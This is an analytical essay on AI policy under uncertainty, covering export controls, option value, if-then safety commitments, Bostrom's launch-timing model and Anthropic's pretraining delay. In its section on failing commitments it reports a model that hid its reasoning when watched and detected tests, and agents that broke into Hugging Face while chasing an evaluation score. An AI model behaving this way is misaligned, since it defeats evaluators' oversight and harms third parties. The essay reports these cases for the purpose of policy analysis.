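The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this problem in a 2014 talk on "crucial considerations", ideas that would overturn someone's view of what to do rather than only adjust it. For example, an official might support limits on chip exports to China because they slow a rival. She then realises that the limits also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Later she might consider that two countries with equal computing power could be readier to sign a treaty, since neither could expect to win a race. Each consideration reverses the one before, and she cannot know how many more there are.

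Ord's essay for Forethought says the White House did consider the danger to its own lead when it drafted the export controls, but was focused on shorter timelines. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the date. Suppose the controls are worth 6 units if advanced AI arrives before China can replace the missing chips, and do 4 units of harm if it arrives afterwards. If p is the chance that it arrives before, their expected value is:

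6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

The controls help if p is above 40% and do harm if it is below, so arrival dates determine whether the controls are worth having. Arrival dates usually affect only how much a policy is worth.

The same question can arise about safety research. Training models on human feedback grew partly out of work on alignment, and it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay observed that companies try to make AI do what its users want as part of normal product development, so safety work can't be cleanly separated from capabilities work. Suppose a new training method would lower the risk of takeover by half a percentage point at any given arrival date for advanced AI, and each extra month of preparation lowers it by 0.2 points. The method does more harm than good if it brings advanced AI forward by more than two and a half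 months, and a researcher's estimate of that speedup could easily be wrong by more than that.

It is also unclear whether open models increase or reduce risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that limiting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure and shuts out most of the researchers who could study it. The AI Futures Project replies with an analogy: a government that needs to act quickly would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither source offers a way to weigh them against each other.

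The philosopher Hilary Greaves described this kind of difficulty in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. She thinks people can ignore what she calls simple cluelessness. For example, helping a stranger across the road might delay a driver, change whom he meets and eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but not helping could do the same, and there is no reason to think either is more likely to. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect effects in both directions and no principled way to compare them. Export controls, open models and some safety research seem to be cases of complex cluelessness.

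One way to express complex cluelessness is to replace a single probability with a range. Suppose the official can't narrow p down further than 20% to 60%. The value of the export controls then runs from −2 to +2. Under a common rule, she can call one option better than another only if it is better at every probability in her range, so she can't say whether the controls are better or worse than nothing. Now suppose the controls are improved so that they are worth one unit more in either case. Their value then runs from −1 to +3, and she still can't say whether they are better than nothing. If the two options had been equal to begin with, any improvement would have made the controls better.

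#### Ways to act anyway

Some people deny that ranges are necessary. The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to show how much anyone knows. He gives heads a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for a coin he suspects is biased in an unknown direction. On this view, the official should think hard, settle on a figure such as 42%, and keep the controls. She can treat the figure as tentative and change it tomorrow.

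This at least lets her decide, and it shows that the decision is close. At 42% the controls are worth only 0.2 units, so she would expect to lose little by choosing wrongly. But that small value depends on the same 42%. At 25%, which she could perhaps just as reasonably have chosen, the controls do 1.5 units of harm. Someone who uses a single figure should therefore also check how far it could move before she would consider it unreasonable. If the break-even point is within that range, her conclusion depends more on which figure she happened to pick than on what she knows about export controls.

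Bostrom responded by looking for things that seem good under many different considerations. He was fairly confident about progress on controlling AI and about international peace and cooperation, and less sure about economic growth. The equivalent for governments is resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, which depends less on predicting which shock is coming. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy because leading experts disagree so strongly about how fast AI will progress and what to do about it.

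Even these choices can go wrong. A programme that trains safety researchers may supply AI companies with people who go on to make models more capable. More cooperation between governments could produce a treaty, but it could also produce an agreement to share power over everyone else. The case for such work is that its harms look smaller and less likely than its benefits. This still requires a judgement about probabilities, though an easier one than export controls require.

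Some researchers have more recently argued that the problem is more basic, because people have not thought of many of the possible outcomes. Philosophers call this unawareness. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that unawareness undermines the usual ways of comparing actions by their total effect on the future. A forecaster can spread her probability over early and late arrival of advanced AI, but she can't assign any to a mechanism nobody has described. An official in 1900, however careful, could not have included the effects of computers in a calculation.

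DiGiovanni doubts that anyone is justified in assuming that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out. Effects that nobody has thought of may be mostly good or mostly bad. For example, many past surprises in AI policy came from rivals adapting to a restriction, and it would be odd to expect future surprises to be evenly balanced. But someone who accepts his argument in full has trouble justifying any action, including doing nothing, by its long-run effects.

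In 2025, Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and colleagues proposed a method they call bracketing, in which the chooser sets aside the effects she is clueless about and decides by the rest. For example, an official might have no idea how export controls would change China's chip industry over 15 years, but be confident that they would delay dangerous military uses by two years. She could then support the controls because of the delay. Many sensible people already decide this way. A serious drawback is that the effects she sets aside may be by far the largest, and how she groups effects can change the answer. If she counts the delay and the change in China's chip industry as a single effect, she is clueless about that effect and has nothing left to decide by.

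For someone who has to act this year, comparing two versions of a policy is often easier than comparing either with having no policy. In the example, the improved export controls are better than the original ones at every value of p, even though the official can't tell whether either version does more good than harm. If her government will keep the controls regardless, she only needs to compare the two versions. Someone deciding whether to introduce the controls also has to compare them with having none, and should put more of her effort into policies for which p doesn't determine whether they help or harm, such as fixing the software flaws that both American and Chinese models can now find.

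## Waiting for evidence and acting before it arrives

An official who can't tell whether export controls do more good than harm could wait until she knows more. Sometimes waiting is the best choice, but other people act in the meantime, and she may lose one of her options before she has an answer.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a scientific review with contributions from 96 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they take on thin evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

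The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes the danger of acting early a little differently, as "entrenching ineffective interventions". The change matters because a needless rule does little harm if a legislature can repeal it the next year, but may last for decades if it creates an agency and companies that profit from it.

Evidence about AI can also go out of date before it is published. Writing on the 2025 International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI published early results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, had until recently thought such a breakthrough was out of reach. He added a note warning that policymakers will often have to weigh new advances without much scientific evidence.

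In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is very unlikely to resolve until there is time only for knee-jerk responses. Someone who waits to be sure before acting is in effect choosing one of the bluntest and least effective options. Forecasts narrow as years pass without advanced AI, but only because the early dates are ruled out, which doesn't help anyone who needed to prepare for them.

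His argument applies less well to other unknowns. A company can find out within weeks whether hired hackers can steal its models. So before deciding to wait, a planner should ask what evidence she expects, when it will arrive and what she will still be able to do then.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how the chance of learning more should affect an irreversible choice. Suppose an authority is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. If it waits, it can still build the dam in ten years, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. An authority that compares only average benefits will flood too readily, because it ignores the chance that it will later learn the valley was worth more than the dam. It can use that knowledge only if the valley is still there. The benefit of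 keeping the choice open is called option value.

In a model with two periods, let b be the benefit of acting during the first period, p(s) the probability of answer s, and u(s) the later payoff from acting if s is true. Doing nothing yields zero. If the answer arrives between the two periods:

Act now = b + Σₛ p(s) · u(s)

Wait and learn = Σₛ p(s) · max[u(s), 0]

Option value = Σₛ p(s) · max[u(s), 0] − max[Σₛ p(s) · u(s), 0]

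The option value is the value of perfect information again, except that only someone who has waited can collect it.

Suppose a company could publish the weights of a new model today or spend a year testing whether the model helps people build weapons. The model has an 80% chance of being harmless. Publishing now yields 4 units in the first year, and after that 10 if the model is harmless or −30 if it is dangerous.

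| Choice | Harmless (80%) | Dangerous (20%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 14 | −26 | 6 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if it is harmless | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 10 | −30 | 2 |

The company should wait, because the expected payoff is 8 if it waits and 6 if it publishes now. Waiting is better only because the tests will give an answer and nobody can recall published weights. If the tests were uninformative, the expected payoff of waiting would fall to 2, and the company should publish now. It should also publish now if it could withdraw the weights after a year, since it would collect the first year's benefit in both cases and avoid the later harm, for an expected payoff of 12.

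Suppose the first year's benefit is 7 instead of 4, perhaps because defenders urgently need the model to find flaws in their software. Publishing now yields 9 and waiting still yields 8, so the company should publish. The break-even point is a first-year benefit of 6, which equals the option value.

In that example, acting is the irreversible step, but lost time can't be recovered either. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that AI agents will be able to disable hospital networks in 18 months. Defences would take 12 months to install, cost 3 units and prevent a loss of 20. If the government starts now, the expected gain is 0.3 × 20 − 3 = 3. If evidence will settle the question in three months, it should wait, because it will then pay for defences only if the danger is real, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 17 = 5.1. But if the evidence will take nine months, the government should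 start now, because defences begun after that would be ready three months too late and waiting would gain nothing.

Many decisions about AI carry risks from both acting too soon and waiting too long. A company can't undo the harm from releasing a model too soon, but holding it back for too long may let a less careful rival take the lead. Option value therefore favours whichever step leaves more useful choices available when the evidence arrives, which isn't always the more cautious step.

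One way to deal with both dangers is to prepare for a slowdown without starting one. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a letter in July saying that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, accept much of the letter's argument. They want the government to take steps now that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

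Such preparation is worth funding only if someone will use it. Suppose tools for slowing AI development cost 2 units, and there is a 25% chance that a slowdown worth 40 units will be needed. The tools are worth 10 units if governments are certain to use them when needed, but only 1 unit, less than they cost, if the chance that governments would use them is 10%.

### If this capability appears, then this safeguard applies

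AI companies have tried to escape the evidence dilemma by deciding in advance what they will do if a particular danger appears. These promises are called if-then commitments. They cost little if the danger never comes, and they let people choose the response before money and rivalry make the choice harder. A complete commitment has four parts:

| Part | What the company has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
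| Threshold | Which ability calls for action | The model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Test | What result counts as evidence of that ability | Novices plan the work far better with the model than without it |
| Response | What has to be in place before going further | Filters that block such help, and protection against theft of the weights |
| Lead time | How early the warning has to come | Long enough before the danger to build the filters |

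Lead time is easy to forget. If the filters take six months to build and the company tests its models every three months, the test should trigger the work at the level of ability the company expects nine months before the danger, because a model might reach that level just after a test and go unnoticed for three months. If progress then runs 1.9 times as fast, as METR found it had at Anthropic, the nine months shrink to less than five and the filters won't be ready in time.

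According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks of this general kind in 2025. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" level of capability, and also during development for those that reach its "Critical" level. Most of these arrangements are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to turn some of them into law.

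Companies have sometimes acted without proof. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The commitment had become to apply the safeguard unless the company could show that the model lacked the ability. This rule is safer when tests are poor, but it also puts more burden on harmless models.

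OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed going further. Companies would agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Progress would therefore stop by default unless there was evidence of safety. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains that come after the first stage of training. Developers could also game it, since a very capable model would score badly if, for instance, it never used the letter Z.

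#### Where these commitments fail

A test stops being useful when models get everything right, because it can show that a model has passed the threshold but not how far past. The company then can't use it to decide which of its stronger safeguards are due. Other tests fail because models pick up signs that they are being tested. Rodriguez describes one such case, OpenAI's Astra, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The model detected that it was in a test about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Inconclusive results are now common, so a commitment needs a rule for them as well as for bad results.

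Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI responded to the evidence only after the harm had happened.

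Models may cross a threshold before the safeguards exist. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares planning to stop when a model looks dangerous to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Thieves may also steal the model, or the recipe for it, from a company that is close to building a dangerous one, before the company has released anything. Westover cites a case in which outside researchers got into Anthropic's systems.

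He would rather slow down without waiting for a finding of danger. He suggests, among other things, barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. This avoids the problem with tests because nobody has to judge whether a particular model is safe, but a harmless model has to wait as long as a dangerous one. A fixed wait is therefore most attractive when tests are unreliable, and a threshold is better when they work. After Astra, the case for a fixed wait looks stronger, at least until testing improves.

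Companies can also rewrite a commitment once it becomes a burden. In 2025, OpenAI added to its framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but dropped that unilateral promise in a new version of its policy in February 2026. A reasonable argument for such changes is that a careful company that stops alone may only give the lead to a careless one. But if every company makes its promise depend on its rivals, one company breaking its promise releases all the others from theirs.

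A commitment can weaken in practice even if its wording stays the same. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, reports that evaluators have not received all the access this implies, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. It adds that the major companies already test their models before release, and that the difficulty is making a bad result stop anything.

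### Bostrom's argument about when to launch

If-then commitments don't specify how long a delay should last. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. On this assumption, called a person-affecting view, it is no loss in itself if future generations never exist.

People alive today have on average about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing, so that everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy young adult and could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If q is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when:

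(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any q below about 97%. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

That calculation compares launching with never launching. Launching later, after more safety work, might be better than either. Each year of waiting lowers the risk, but some people who would have benefited die in the meantime. The table gives the best wait in a simplified model where, each year before the launch, one person in forty dies and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion.

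| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2½ years | 4 years | 4½ years |

If the risk starts at 20% and each year of waiting cuts it by 5% of its current level, the first year lowers it by one percentage point. During that year, 2.5% of people die who would otherwise have had an 80% chance of a very long life. That loss is equivalent to two points, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If each year instead cuts the risk by 20% of its current level, the first year lowers it by four points, and waiting is worthwhile. Each further year lowers the risk by less, and after about three years waiting is no longer worthwhile.

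Bostrom's own models are more detailed but show much the same pattern. In them, launching soon is best if the risk is low, unless safety work is extremely fast. At higher risks the best delay is usually a few years, and it is much longer only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

Other inputs can matter as much as the risk. An annual death rate of one in forty matches a life expectancy of 40 years, but fewer than one person in a hundred now dies each year. At a rate of 0.75%, the three-year wait in the middle of the table becomes about eight and a half years. Someone who values each future year 3% less than the one before gains much less from a very long life, so her break-even risk for launching rather than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. Giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old or ill, favours launching sooner. A better quality of life after the launch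 also raises the risk worth taking.

For many of these settings, Bostrom recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety researchers can learn much more once they have the actual system to study, so a month of delay at that point lowers the risk more than a month now. Westover's cliff is the obvious objection, because the plan puts all the waiting when thieves have the most to steal, companies have the most to gain from going ahead, and the system may already be able to escape. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

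Most critics of the paper object to its moral assumption, which largely determines the answer. In 2003, Bostrom counted all possible future people equally and calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He has replied that philosophers often work out what a theory implies without endorsing it, and that governments care more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future. The critics answer that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating that they depend on the moral assumption, and that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if the people now alive could finish their lives happily.

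Each side is partly right about governments, which don't give all future people the same weight as people alive today but do care about extinction. People alive today also care whether humanity outlives them, and a person-affecting view can count that concern. If they value humanity's survival as much as their own extra centuries of life, the best wait in the middle of the table rises from about three years to a little over six. A minister who cares about distant descendants should therefore wait longer than Bostrom's basic calculation suggests, though not for millions of years.

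His calculation also depends on how fast safety work lowers the risk, and there is little evidence about that. In the table, changing the yearly reduction in risk from 5% to 20% changes the advice from launching now to waiting three years. A short delay would be useful if it showed how quickly the risk can fall.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model in November 2026. It postponed the start to January, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. In the announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. No incident prompted the decision. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals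 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Anthropic will postpone the start again if it needs to.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the team thinks is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose weeks of its lead over rivals while its research continues, and the postponed model can use the results.

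Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, during which a company can't use a new model to develop its successor. Lifland, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, have estimated what these waits would achieve if companies applied them to every new model:

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
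|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

All these figures come from versions of the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longer wait falls far short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

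But days of delay are a poor measure of what the six weeks are worth. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If better security removed a 10% chance that someone would steal the new model and erase a six-month lead, it would save 18 days of that lead on average. Theft is also irreversible, which is a reason to do the security work before the model exists.

The delay can't show whether the next model will be dangerous, because there is no model to test. The 14-day wait could reveal more about that, since it comes after training. By January, Anthropic could still learn several things that bear on real decisions:

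| What Anthropic could find out | Decision it could change |
|---|---|
| Whether hired attackers can still steal model weights | Whether to start pretraining or postpone it again |
| Whether new alignment methods work on the models it already has | Which methods to use in the next one |
| Whether rivals also slow down or use the time to catch up | Whether to delay again without them |

The first is the clearest case of option value. If the attackers succeed and Anthropic postpones training until it has fixed the weakness, the test will have been worth running. If Anthropic would start in January whatever they found, the test can't affect that decision, though the security work may still be useful.

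Outsiders can't tell which of these describes Anthropic. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Anthropic's stock market prospectus is some evidence against that, because it had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the company probably did move something.

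When Anthropic temporarily changed its pace earlier, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic could meet part of that need before January by publishing the kind of attack its security has to withstand and the result that would make it wait longer. The evaluators already working inside the company could then check whether it kept to these criteria.
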